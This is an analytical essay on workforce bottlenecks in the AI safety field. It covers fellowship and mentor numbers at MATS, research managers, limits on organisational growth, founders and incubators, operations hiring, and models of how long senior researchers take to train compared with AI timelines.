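Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Only about a tenth of them would be MATS fellows, since MATS has more than 250 fellows a year, according to its *Program Talent Manager* (2026).

Kidd estimates that the field grows by about 25% a year. If 3,000 people work in AI safety and 5% leave each year, growth and departures together create about 900 openings a year. Some of those go to operations staff, policy experts and people who never did a fellowship. Even if fellows took all of them, more than half of the year's fellows would not get one.

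The real gap could be smaller. Some fellows return to a degree, and the total counts others twice because they go on to a second fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of more than 600 alumni, found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, another research programme. The field may also be growing faster than before. Kidd said that the research nonprofit FAR AI was doubling its staff each year and Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling. If the whole field doubled in 2026, there would be more openings than fellows. The middle of the range seems more likely, with jobs for many fellows but not for most.

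Getting into a fellowship is hard too. Zurek found acceptance rates below 3% at many programmes. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers from 2,203 applications for summer 2026, or 5.7%. Such rates exaggerate how many people the field turns away, because the same people apply to several programmes. Someone who applied to ten programmes with a 3% acceptance rate would have a 26% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. The true chance is lower for most people, since programmes look for similar things.

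MATS has added mentors much faster than fellows. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors (4.4 fellows per mentor), *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors (1.7), and *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors (1.2). If a lack of mentors were holding the fellowship back, this ratio should have risen. However, the ratio doesn't measure how many hours each mentor gives, and some fellows now join a whole research group, where several listed mentors may share the work.

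### Why some places stay empty

Zurek also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This is surprising if thousands of able applicants are competing for mentors' time. If a programme already has an empty place and a willing mentor, adding another mentor would not help fill that place.

A mentorship programme may leave a place empty because its staff believe the next applicant isn't worth the mentor's time. This can be sensible, since a weak fellow could take four hours a week from someone whose own research is valuable. In that case, the programme is short of applicants who are nearly ready. yams and colleagues wrote that MATS does better by selecting people who are "90 percent of the way there" than by training even a fast learner from scratch.

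Or the staff may be rejecting people who would have done well. In three MATS cohorts, information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test strongly predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. These results understate how well selection works, because mentors rated only the people who got in, who probably had similar test scores. Still, a programme this unsure about its applicants should be slow to leave places empty, and it will rarely find out when it has rejected a good applicant.

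Other programmes do run out of room. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes "near misses", people who would have been a good fit but whom programmes lacked the capacity to take. For summer 2026, MATS's mentors ranked 189 applicants, and 63 of them went on a waiting list. So for every two people who received offers, mentors had apparently found one more who was suitable. An easy improvement would be for full programmes to pass their waiting lists, with the applicants' permission, to programmes with empty places.

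### Research managers

MATS tries to make better use of mentors' time by employing research managers, who meet fellows regularly, help them plan, keep projects on schedule and help resolve problems between fellows and mentors. When MATS introduced such support in winter 2022–23, one aim was to separate help from evaluation, because a fellow who is badly stuck may not want to tell a mentor who will later write their reference.

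According to MATS, fellows estimate that research managers help them get 18% more done. Each manager works with about six fellows, so would add 1.08 fellows' worth of work. Adding another fellow would take up more of a mentor's time, whereas adding a manager might save some. The 18% estimate appeared in a post advertising the job. Daniel Filan, the senior research manager who made the calculation, said it was plausible but not obvious that the numbers could be taken at face value.

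The gain for mentors looks smaller. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median mentor told MATS that research management had helped them get 10% more done and given them four more productive hours, and valued it at $3,000. If that means four hours over the whole programme, it would be enough time to supervise one beginner for one week in the earlier example. Research managers seem to do more to help fellows make good use of a mentor than to let the mentor take on extra fellows.

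Research managers are also hard to hire. They need enough research experience to give useful feedback, and many have advanced degrees in technical subjects. But Zurek points out that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so employers can look beyond the small group who could lead a research programme. This makes research managers a promising remedy, though they can do little to replace a mentor's judgement about which problem to study.

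### Groups, professors and longer placements

Mentors can also supervise people in groups. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, does this in his part of MATS. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates, after which he keeps only some of them for the full programme. This lets one mentor see many people at work before choosing, which is better evidence than a form or a test. But he doesn't go on to supervise all 32, so the example supports groups more as a way to select people than as a way to train them.

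Universities have many machine learning professors, who already know how to supervise and can correct a faulty experiment as well as anyone. Their choice of problems may suit AI safety less well. Academics told the 2024 interviewers that they valued work connecting today's language models to older ideas in AI, while AI companies and most small safety groups care about the current models for their own sake. Safety employers also give a professor's reference little weight at first. A professor who already studies how models fail, working alongside a research manager with contacts in the field, could avoid much of this. An organisation that had hired two or three of that professor's students would know how far to trust the professor's next reference.

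Longer placements would give employers more evidence about candidates. Some employers told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research. Like a short trial, a longer placement finds people who are already independent, but it can also help others become independent.

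Long placements, however, reduce the number of fellows a mentor can take. A mentor with room for three fellows at a time can take twelve a year for three months each, or three for the whole year. If the field already has more trained juniors than it can employ, three people who no longer need supervision are probably worth more than twelve who do. MATS has moved some way towards longer placements. Kidd said about 75% of fellows continue into an extension, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a ten-week programme with an optional 6 to 12 months of further funding. MATS was also considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

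### Too few mentors, too little time or too little reward

Plenty of people are willing to mentor. For its winter 2024–25 cohort of about 80 fellows, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together wanted 223 fellows. Twelve advisers from research groups, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the prospective mentors. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, along with some between 5 and 7 who would widen the range of research.

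People who are willing to mentor may not be good at it. But MATS chose its cut-offs for mentors partly to fit the size of the cohort, so some of those it rejected may have been quite capable. MATS reported that it then tried to add mentors from further down the list, had less success than it hoped, and took only 77 fellows. A lack of volunteer mentors did not keep the cohort to that size.

MATS has found many mentors while employers say they have too few supervisors, possibly because mentoring is a much smaller commitment than managing employees. A researcher may be happy to mentor for a few hours a week during a ten-week summer program but unwilling to spend half their working time supervising employees for years. The shortage is mostly of time from senior people whose judgement employers trust, and they already spend much of that time managing colleagues or doing research.

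Incentives make the shortage worse. An organisation that lets a senior researcher mentor outsiders loses some of that person's time, and another organisation may hire the people they mentor. Each organisation therefore has reason to offer less mentoring than would be best for the field. When MATS asked mentors what they gained, common answers included helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. Their employers benefit directly from only some of these. Zurek adds that AI safety gives researchers more status and reward than people in other roles, even leaders, which gives good researchers a reason to avoid management.

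Funders could find out how much incentives matter by paying for mentoring. If a senior researcher costs $300,000 a year and works 40 hours a week, supervising a beginner for four hours a week would add $30,000 to the beginner's annual cost. A foundation could offer twenty research groups this sum for each beginner they supervise. If most accepted and the beginners did well, the shortage of mentors would have been largely due to incentives, and fairly cheap to fix. If most refused, their senior researchers' time must be worth far more to them than it costs in salary.

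## Founders, managers and operations staff

Experienced people in an organisation recruit, plan, raise money and settle disputes as well as supervising research. Each new employee adds to this work before taking any of it over, so even an organisation with plenty of money can be unable to hire quickly. The field can get round this by starting new organisations, but those need founders, and both old and new organisations need people to run their operations.

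### Penrose's limit on growth

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that the time of a firm's existing managers limits how fast it can grow, even if it can buy everything else it needs. According to the summary of her argument in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007), managers who know the firm must at least understand and approve every expansion. They work as a team, and much of what they know is too complex to write down, so a manager hired from outside can learn it only by working alongside them. The existing managers therefore have to run the firm, plan its growth and train new managers.

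Suppose a safety nonprofit has 20 staff. Four are experienced managers, who together work 160 hours a week. Each of the other 16 takes up four hours of the managers' time a week. A newcomer takes up eight hours a week in the first year, including recruitment time.

| Managers' hours per week | Hiring 6 people | Hiring 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing staff | 64 | 64 |
| Fundraising, planning and other duties | 48 | 48 |
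| Newcomers | 48 | 160 |
| Total | 160 | 272 |

Six newcomers use up all the spare time, so the organisation can grow by 30% in a year. To double, it would need 112 more hours a week, or nearly three more managers. If three of the 20 newcomers were managers, they would be little help at first, because they would be learning the organisation too. The existing managers would have to neglect their staff or stop raising money. A firm that grows very fast in one period tends to stall in the next, partly because its managers were too busy to train anyone to share their work. Economists call this the Penrose effect.

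The organisation could double safely only if each newcomer took up 2.4 hours a week, which is less than its existing staff need. This is another reason for employers to insist on recruits who can work alone. Growing slowly also increases the number of newcomers the organisation can take on. If one employee becomes a manager after the first year, it will have 26 staff and enough spare time for eight newcomers.

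Economists have found some evidence for the effect. Tan and Mahoney (2005) predicted that a fast-growing firm would later slow down. In 2007, they described the earlier tests as supportive but not robust, with results that depend on the kind of firm and expansion. Their own data on Japanese manufacturers in the United States supported a related idea, that firms sustain growth better if they send more experienced staff from headquarters when they open a subsidiary. A safety group opening a second office might also do better to send some of its best managers than to recruit a whole team locally.

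In some studies, American chains grew faster through franchising than by opening their own outlets, since a franchise owner does much of the managing. University AI safety groups work in a similar way. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Kairos, which supports these groups, had only three employees until spring 2026 because students run the groups themselves.

Some safety teams have grown much faster than the 30% in the example. FAR AI was doubling its staff each year, and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled in about a year. These teams may have started with spare management time or hired unusually independent people. Coefficient's team was also small, so tripling it took few hires. It is therefore better to think of growth as getting harder with speed than as having a fixed maximum rate.

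### The case for more organisations

Marius Hobbhahn argued in September 2023 that existing AI safety organisations could not grow fast enough to employ all the good people who wanted to join. He had recently started one, Apollo Research, and said this made him biased. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he thought the applicants in that round alone could probably staff a handful of new organisations.

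He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as much talent as places. The lower figure counted people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting, and the higher one counted people who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He had no solid method for this estimate and kept some of his evidence private. Still, the wide range suggests that someone would have to train most of the unused talent.

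Hobbhahn didn't think independent research could absorb these people, because grants were hard to get, few people with a family or an established career would take the risk, and most people work better in a team. He proposed that funders offer groups of up to five a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person to cover a year of salaries, computing and office costs. He thought little would be lost even if more than half of the groups failed, since many of their members would otherwise have done no safety work and could later join another group.

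He also argued that existing organisations could not grow the field fast enough. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme about 400,000, while he put the number working on alignment at 100 to 500. If alignment is as hard as those projects, the field has to grow about a thousandfold. He wanted it to grow tenfold every two years, and thought existing organisations could manage at most tenfold every four, or 78% a year. McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply that the whole field grew by about 40% a year. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose, because much of its workforce built and ran factories, and nobody knows whether alignment needs anything similar.

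Some people objected that the field lacked good research plans, not organisations. Hobbhahn replied that a new group could spend its first year replicating other people's results or taking on projects that established groups had no time for, and develop its own ideas later. To those who said the field lacked mentors, he replied that many capable mentors worked at AI companies where they supervised few newcomers, and that fairly junior people could learn to mentor if given the chance. He accepted that a safety group might accidentally speed up AI development, but thought a group with less than about $50 million could not train models close to the best.

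Hobbhahn's reply about mentors is weaker than his others. A new organisation gives someone a chance to learn to supervise, but until that person has learned, its junior staff may get worse guidance than they would elsewhere. Penrose's argument also applies to new organisations, because they avoid the limits of an existing management team only by having no team at the start. Hobbhahn himself said that in normal circumstances it is much smarter to join an existing organisation and help it grow. One reader had believed the same about AI safety, but changed his mind after several groups told him how hard they found it to expand.

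People have founded many organisations since. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS credits Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit that also invests in startups, with helping launch seven, including the interpretability company Goodfire and the research group Transluce. He lists six AI security startups that launched with venture capital in 2025, and counts about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. Much of what Hobbhahn asked for has therefore happened, but the field now trains more newcomers than its organisations can employ.

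### Whether founders are scarce

Kidd's main argument is that AI safety, which grew out of movements led by academics and programmers, still gives more status to original research than to building an organisation. Researchers also tend to get better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, so a talented person who could do either job has good reason to choose research. He adds that the cautious, sceptical people who worry about AI are rarely the kind who start companies. In his view, funders have made the problem worse by sometimes deliberately holding back the growth of young groups.

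Kidd supports this with figures from MATS. Applications from mentors were growing by 50% a year and applications from would-be fellows even faster, while the number of working researchers was growing by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times its present size in eight years. Kidd wants it to be 10 to 100 times larger by then, which would require annual growth of 33% to 78%. He concludes that founders and training programmes are the main constraints. He is a founder and runs a training programme, and he acknowledges the conflict of interest. He also admits that many of his claims lack the evidence he would like.

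The strongest criticism came from a commenter who also wants more people to start organisations. The commenter argued that employing more people doesn't require new founders, because companies such as Anthropic can already absorb a great many. A new organisation is most valuable when it does something the others neglect, which requires a founder who understands the problem well. The best founders had usually shown this understanding in their writing. Unlike a startup, a safety group can't rely on customers to tell it when it has gone wrong. The commenter expected that most young people who founded companies "in AI safety" without this understanding would end up selling training environments to AI developers.

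Kidd replied that he knew of only two such companies, compared with his figure of 150 organisations that promote safety. The commenter answered that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would follow. Both could be right, because a low count in 2025 is weak evidence of what founders will do now that there is more money in it.

They also disagreed about whether fast growth lowers quality. Kidd thought training programmes and funders could keep their standards high, and noted that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025. The commenter thought the typical MATS fellow had become less knowledgeable about AI risk over the same period. The acceptance rate can't settle this, because it would also fall if the programme attracted many more applicants who wanted a prestigious job and had learned how to look suitable.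 Kidd also cited rising ratings from mentors, which are better evidence of technical skill but not of the judgement a founder needs.

Even if AI safety undervalues founders, it may still have enough of them. Zurek suspected a shortage but found no solid evidence for one. Everything she read on the subject relied on anecdotes or reasoning from vague information, and she knew of no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) that had published data on a lack of promising founders. She guessed that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations each year, fewer survive, and perhaps only a handful make much difference. She also suggested that there may instead be enough potential founders but too little support for them.

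Zurek also noted that founders usually need credibility to get into an incubator or raise money, and in AI safety that credibility comes mostly from research. Someone who could run an organisation very well but has never published a paper may therefore be turned down. The field would then appear to lack founders because its own selection process had excluded them. Reviewing rejected funding applications would help to show how often this happens, particularly if independent judges could distinguish weak plans from good plans by people with unusual backgrounds.

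### Incubators and what they publish

The nonprofit Catalyze Impact runs one of the best-known incubators in the field. Participants can arrive with an idea or look for one during the programme. According to its *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open*, they test possible co-founders by working with them, get advice from entrepreneurs and other experts, meet donors and investors, and can ask for a stipend. Its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* invites donors who can give at least $15,000 a year, and investors with at least $20,000 a year to invest, to consider funding new organisations. This could help founders get their first money from someone other than the field's largest funder.

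*Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* describes a pilot programme that attracted more than 200 applicants and produced 11 organisations. Participants said the programme had either made their organisation possible or saved them 11 months on average. The new organisations include Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks, and AI Leadership Collective, which runs fellowships for AI company employees who want to start safety projects at work.

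Catalyze says in its job advertisements that funding exists and the bottleneck is a lack of talented founders. Its figures don't establish this. More than 200 people wanted to found something, and a programme that accepts few of them may lack either good applicants or places. The 11-month figure comes from founders' own estimates of what would have happened without help, and they may have overstated the benefit of a programme that had just helped them. It would be more informative to know how many of the 11 organisations were still working two years later, and with how much funding.

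Ronak Mehta, a founder who went through Catalyze, has published a detailed account of the failure of Coordinal Research, which he started to build a system that would carry out safety experiments automatically. He and a co-founder raised $125,000 in 2025, after months of unsuccessful grant applications. He wrote that more than half of that kind of sum goes on computing and contractors, and that the rest can't pay two salaries in the San Francisco area for more than six months. He parted with two co-founders and was often left doing the engineering, cloud infrastructure and administration alone. Meanwhile, AI companies released tools that did much of what he was building. Coefficient considered a $1 million budget for a year and turned it down in April 2026, citing too little research experience.

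Mehta blames himself for some of this, including building too much before showing it to anyone. His case also shows that a founder can be available and still not produce an organisation. He suspects that grants too small for the work can do more harm than good, because they keep a founder trying without giving the project a fair chance. That is a serious objection to giving small sums to as many groups as possible, though Hobbhahn's starter package would have given a team of two up to $600,000.

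*AI Safety and Entrepreneurship*, a list of resources for founders, names about a dozen incubators, accelerators and similar programmes, along with investors interested in safety. It also lists fiscal sponsors such as Ashgro, which are established charities that handle money and legal duties for new projects. A sponsor saves a researcher from setting up payroll and accounts before the first experiment, but it can't manage the researcher's staff.

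### Which operations roles need knowledge of the field

Hobbhahn feared that a lack of operations staff would hold Apollo back, but found plenty of good candidates and outside help. In 2026 Zurek described operations roles as among the hardest to fill. Both can be true if small new groups mostly need capable generalists, while growing groups need someone who has built payroll, recruitment and management systems before. Zurek found the clearest shortage among heads of operations and chiefs of staff, drawing partly on five interviews she held with senior operations professionals. An organisation without either may be unable to hire several researchers it could afford.

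She divides the work into two kinds. "Hard" operations, such as finance and law, use skills that are much the same everywhere, so organisations can usually recruit from outside the field. An accountant doesn't need to understand interpretability to close an interpretability group's books. "Soft" operations, such as running a fellowship or managing recruitment, involve more judgements about AI safety. Someone choosing between two fellows' projects, for example, has to know which one other researchers would find useful. The organisation's size also matters, because in a group of six, the person who does the accounts may also answer enquiries from funders and researchers, and so needs to know the field.

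Field-building usually needs the most background knowledge. A field-builder may have to decide whom to train and which employers to approach, and predict which skills the field will lack in two years. Zurek needed six months on a full-time fellowship, with a mentor and many introductions, to move into field-building from organising effective altruism groups. She thought there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety and effective altruism.

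A commenter found this astounding. The Sierra Club, a US environmental group, has chapters in every state and about four million members, and labour, religious and public health movements have decades of experience in recruiting and organising people. Zurek had already explained to another reader that such people exist but share no community or job title through which employers could find them. The problem is finding them rather than a lack of them. Recruiters could start with the staff lists of organisations that have built a profession or a movement.

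Zurek thinks, based on anecdotal evidence, that organisations filling senior roles often have to choose between committed juniors and experienced outsiders who don't share their aims. The better choice depends on which part of the job takes longer to learn. A junior may need ten years to become a good head of operations, whereas an experienced operations director could probably learn enough about AI safety within a year, with help from colleagues. For a field-builder who decides which research to support, deep knowledge of the field may matter more than experience managing a large team. An organisation could also split a job, putting an outsider in charge of systems and staff while a founder keeps the decisions that depend on research.

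Commitment is harder to teach than facts about AI, and it matters when nobody can easily check the work. But employers may overestimate how much each role needs. A finance director who likes the job and does it well is useful even without strong views on the future of AI.

The usual route into the field suits neither group well. Research fellowships give newcomers contacts, references and knowledge, but they select for research skill. Most organisers of university AI safety groups, who might make good field-builders, want to become researchers. Zurek says generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. A few programmes, such as the Generator Residency run by Kairos and Constellation, now train people for this work.

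### Experienced people trying to enter

Interviews published in 2026 covered 18 experienced professionals who were trying to join AI safety or had already done so, and 7 organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as government, law, technology and health care. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had made, and at least three had given up secure, well-paid jobs for it.

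Employers said they were receiving huge numbers of applications, including 670 for one special projects role. Some were clearly written by AI tools, and some applicants could not discuss the experience on their CVs. But one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to go further. Impressive CVs did not reliably predict performance. At one organisation, candidates with strong operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

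One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Others described interviewers who knew little about the profession they were assessing, and advertisements that combined several unrelated jobs. Many candidates never learned why an employer had rejected them. If 500 people spend four hours each applying for one job, the unsuccessful applicants spend almost 2,000 hours in total. If only a tenth are serious candidates, that is still 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work.

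Five people involved in hiring independently described questions about candidates' values that in practice tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as whether candidates knew its vocabulary and which events they had attended. Three organisations said they had trouble judging qualifications from outside that community. These accounts partly support the earlier complaint that employers prefer a short time in the movement to long experience elsewhere. After the interviews were published, someone with more than 20 years in public health reported hearing several times that former government employees were too rigid for AI work, even though public health staff often have to act quickly on poor information.

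The sample can't show how common these problems are. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the interviewers' previous article, and people who had struggled were probably more likely to respond than people who found a job quickly. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still looking. The interviews don't show that rejected candidates would have done well, either. The employers' descriptions of their methods are more convincing, because employers had little reason to make their methods sound worse than they were.

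Some organisations preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk hiring the wrong person. This can be reasonable, depending on how easily they can correct a mistake. Suppose an organisation needs a manager for the next two years. A careful search takes eight months and finds a good one 80% of the time, while a quick search takes two months and finds a good one 60% of the time. If the organisation can't replace whoever it hires, the careful search provides 12.8 months of good work on average and the quick one 13.2. The quick search is still worse if a bad manager does more damage than two months of good work would repair.

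If the organisation dismisses a bad manager after four months and repeats the same kind of search once, the careful search provides 13.4 months of good work and the quick one 17. The quick search remains better unless each bad hire destroys the equivalent of about 11 months of good work. So an organisation that uses paid trials, and is willing to end them, can reasonably decide much faster.

One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former programme for graduates entering the American civil service. Candidates took one national assessment of skills such as writing and analysis. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency, and those hired had two paid years in which they and the agency could judge the fit. AI safety has no single employer to run such a scheme, but twenty organisations could agree to accept the same test. Employers would save time,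 and candidates would not have to prove the same skills for every application.

Attempts to match experienced people with employers have had mixed results. High Impact Professionals, which serves several causes besides AI safety, has a directory of more than 4,000 people looking for work at organisations like these, and had confirmed 22 hires from it by 2025. Its training programme did better. Of the 130 participants in 2024, 43 moved into jobs the organisation considered high-impact. Some of them might have moved anyway, but the contrast suggests that a list of candidates is of little use unless someone also helps to assess and prepare them.

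Arkose (2025), a field-building group, held individual calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78% said the first call sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only about half of participants gave feedback straight after a call, so the percentage may leave out many who found it less useful. Arkose applied to all the major funders of AI safety field-building and several minor ones, and closed because none gave it enough money to continue. The funders may have had good reasons to doubt its results, but Arkose said it received little or no feedback on its applications.

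## How long it takes to train a senior researcher

The AI safety field can train more senior researchers, but they will help only if they finish training in time. Estimates of the lead time, from the start of someone's training to the work they trained for, range from a few weeks to more than five years. Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure the time to a first useful result, while others measure the time to independent work or to supervising others.

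### From a first result to supervising others

People with technical skills can sometimes start useful work within months. According to 80,000 Hours, Daniel Ziegler left a machine-learning doctorate at Stanford that might have taken six years, and got a job at OpenAI after about six weeks of preparation. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes an engineer who expected the move to take a few years but found a policy job three months after quitting. Both are success stories, and they show how long it took to get a job offer, not to produce results. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, Google DeepMind's safety team was probably willing to interview engineers who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Three hundred hours is less than two months of full-time work. MATS fellows also do their first project in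 about three months, though MATS picks people who are nearly ready.

Learning to work independently takes longer. In well-run university groups, new doctoral students often work closely with older students before they run their own projects. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan suggest that students start pursuing their own ideas after the first year or two. 80,000 Hours says that a doctorate takes four to six years, and that applicants may first need to work as research assistants for a year or two to get a place.

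Some people become senior researchers faster. About 10% of the MATS alumni who took part before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. MATS had only 31 fellows in summer 2022, so most of these founders probably started their organisations less than four years after starting the programme. But many must have had research experience before MATS, and founding an organisation doesn't prove that someone can judge research well.

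Adam Gleave, who enjoyed his own doctorate, estimates in a post with colleagues that it takes around five years to become a research lead, meaning someone who generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to results. Research leads can usually supervise juniors too. 80,000 Hours says the vast majority of them have a doctorate, though some start as engineers on other people's projects. According to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. A doctorate therefore isn't essential, but these examples don't show how long it takes to become a research lead without one. One commenter on Gleave's post thought five years as a research engineer would teach research skills at least as well as most doctorates, which would make the two routes about equally long.

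None of these estimates is based on data about how long people took. MATS could provide such data, because it lists the fellows and mentors in each cohort. Matching the names would show how many fellows became mentors and how many years it took them.

Gleave says progress is slow because researchers learn judgement from feedback, and an experiment can take six months to show whether an idea was any good. At that rate, someone working alone would test ten ideas in five years. A mentor who comments on a new idea every week could give about 250 verdicts in the same time. Some would be wrong, so Gleave advises students to learn how several good researchers think. He thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, or about 130 hours over five years. Training a senior researcher may therefore take less of a mentor's time than the length of the training suggests.

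### How training time limits growth

Suppose each senior researcher starts training one future senior a year, training takes T years, and nobody leaves. The people who become senior today started T years ago, when there were fewer seniors to train them. If the number of seniors grows at a steady rate g, there were exp(−gT) times as many then as now. Each of them took on one person a year, so this fraction is also today's growth rate:

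g = exp(−gT)

The solution is a continuously compounded growth rate of about 57% a year when T is 1, 35% when T is 3 and 27% when T is 5, so the number of seniors rises by 76%, 42% and 30% over a full year. The table starts with an invented figure of 100 seniors at the start of 2027.

| Years of training | Growth rate g | Seniors at the end of 2030, if training is already under way | Seniors at the end of 2030, if training starts from nothing |
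|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 967 | 617 |
| 3 | 35% | 405 | 200 |
| 5 | 27% | 289 | 100 |

The third column assumes that enough people started training before 2027 to keep growth steady. The last column assumes that nobody did, so a three-year programme produces its first 100 seniors during 2030 and a five-year programme produces none by the end of that year. AI safety is somewhere in between, with plenty of fellows and doctoral students, but nobody knows how many are on course to become senior.

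Training more people can make up for slow training, but only later. If each senior researcher took on two trainees a year instead of one, five-year training would give the same 35% growth as three-year training does with one. But if nobody were already in training, five-year training would still produce no new senior researchers before 2032. If only half the trainees ever become senior, growth with five-year training and one new trainee per senior each year falls from 27% to 19%.

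### The argument from short timelines

Long training can look like a waste to people with short AI timelines, who expect AI to match or replace human researchers within a few years, because the trainee may finish after the most important work is over. Gleave accepts this for people who expect transformative AI within five years. He thinks a doctorate is a much better choice if transformative AI is ten years away, because it leaves about five years to work as a research lead.

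Forecasts don't show which case is right. In the February 2026 survey of people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, the median respondent put a 25% chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Half the respondents put the year by which AGI was 50% likely between 2031 and 2036, but the full range was 2027 to 2045. Several said their dates would be earlier if the definition excluded physical jobs, one of them by one to three years.

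People who attend a summit on existential risk are more likely than most to expect AGI soon. In a late 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks or occupations. The middle half of their answers ran from about 2045 to after 2120. AI has progressed rapidly in the three years since, so the latest dates deserve less weight now, but even forecasters known for short timelines are very unsure. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2195.

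AI may also take over research well before it can do most other jobs. Jack Clark of Anthropic has estimated a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that forecasters he trusted had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at about 10%. These forecasts are compatible with the summit's median of 2033, because automating AI research doesn't require robots or the ability to do most office work.

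In a simple model, human research stops being useful at some unknown time, and the chance of this is the same every year until it happens. The half-life H is the number of years by which there is a 50% chance that it has happened. Someone who trains for T years before doing any useful work has a 2^(−T/H) chance of finishing in time. If they do, they can expect as many useful years of work as someone starting today. So training is worthwhile only if it makes them more than 2^(T/H) times as productive.

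| Half-life | Gain needed from 1 year of training | From 3 years | From 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 7 years | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 25 years | 1.03 times | 1.09 times | 1.15 times |

A half-life of two years roughly fits Clark's forecast, if automating AI research would make human safety researchers useless. Seven years roughly fits the summit's median, and 25 years fits someone who expects AGI around 2050. Nobody has measured how much five years of training improves research. One commenter on Gleave's post thought a doctorate could plausibly make someone's research three times as good. A threefold improvement would justify five years of training if the half-life is seven years, but not if it is two.

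That commenter was replying to another, who had warned that people confuse AI arriving within ten years with AI arriving in about ten years, and had argued that if it could come next year, people should start research as soon as possible. But the distinction can also favour training. If human research were certain to stop being useful in exactly seven years, a five-year course would leave two years of work instead of seven, so it would have to make someone 3.5 times as productive to be worthwhile. If the usefulness of human research instead had a half-life of seven years, the course would need to provide only a 1.6-fold gain, because the trainee might have decades to use what they learned.

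In the model, every year of research is equally valuable. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd advises people to plan around the years when they can do the most good, which may be those just before and after AGI. If the transition is slow, important work could remain 10 or 15 years after AGI. He thinks everyone should plan for at least five or ten years, but that plans should also depend on a person's current position. A senior government official can do a lot now, while a new graduate has more to gain from training. The field could therefore prepare for both short and long timelines by having different people prepare for each.

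Todd also argues that even someone with five years left should spend one of them training if it makes them 20% more productive. This is slightly too optimistic, because four years at the higher rate produce 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with five without training. To make up the difference, the trainee would need to do a fifth of a normal year's work during the training year.

### Useful work during training

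Trainees often do much more than a fifth of the useful work they would have done otherwise. With a half-life of two years, five years of training has to make someone 5.7 times as productive if they do nothing useful in the meantime. The required gain falls to 3.3-fold if they do half as much useful work as they would have done without training, and to 1.9-fold if they do 80% as much. The choice of doctoral topic can therefore matter as much as the forecast.

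80,000 Hours similarly argues that a doctoral student with a good mentor and topic may do work as useful as they would in an early job, where they would also spend the first couple of years learning. A student can also drop out if AI seems to be arriving sooner than expected. 80,000 Hours concludes that how well a doctorate suits someone usually matters more than when AI arrives.

The useful share of a doctorate varies widely. One commenter on Gleave's post pointed to Stephen Casper, who did AI safety research during his doctorate. Another, with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, guessed that students usually spend less than 1% of their time learning to develop and evaluate research programmes. A student in an unrelated subject could easily spend five years on work that contributes nothing to AI safety.

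If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from larger versions of today's leading models, which are harder to study at a university than at a company. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* gives this as a reason why doctorates look worse if timelines are very short. A student who expects AGI soon therefore has even more reason to choose a topic that doesn't depend on access to those models.

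### Recruiting people who are already senior

Established scientists from other fields can already lead research, so recruiting them would avoid much of this delay. Gleave considers professors in top departments comparable to senior team leads at the best companies. They would still have to learn which results matter for safety, but 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year.

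In the growth model, suppose that 50 established scientists join each year from the start of 2027 and each needs a year to learn the field. They would add 150 seniors by the end of 2030, before a new five-year programme had produced any. Some may need longer, but even if each needed two years, they would add 100 and double the number of seniors.

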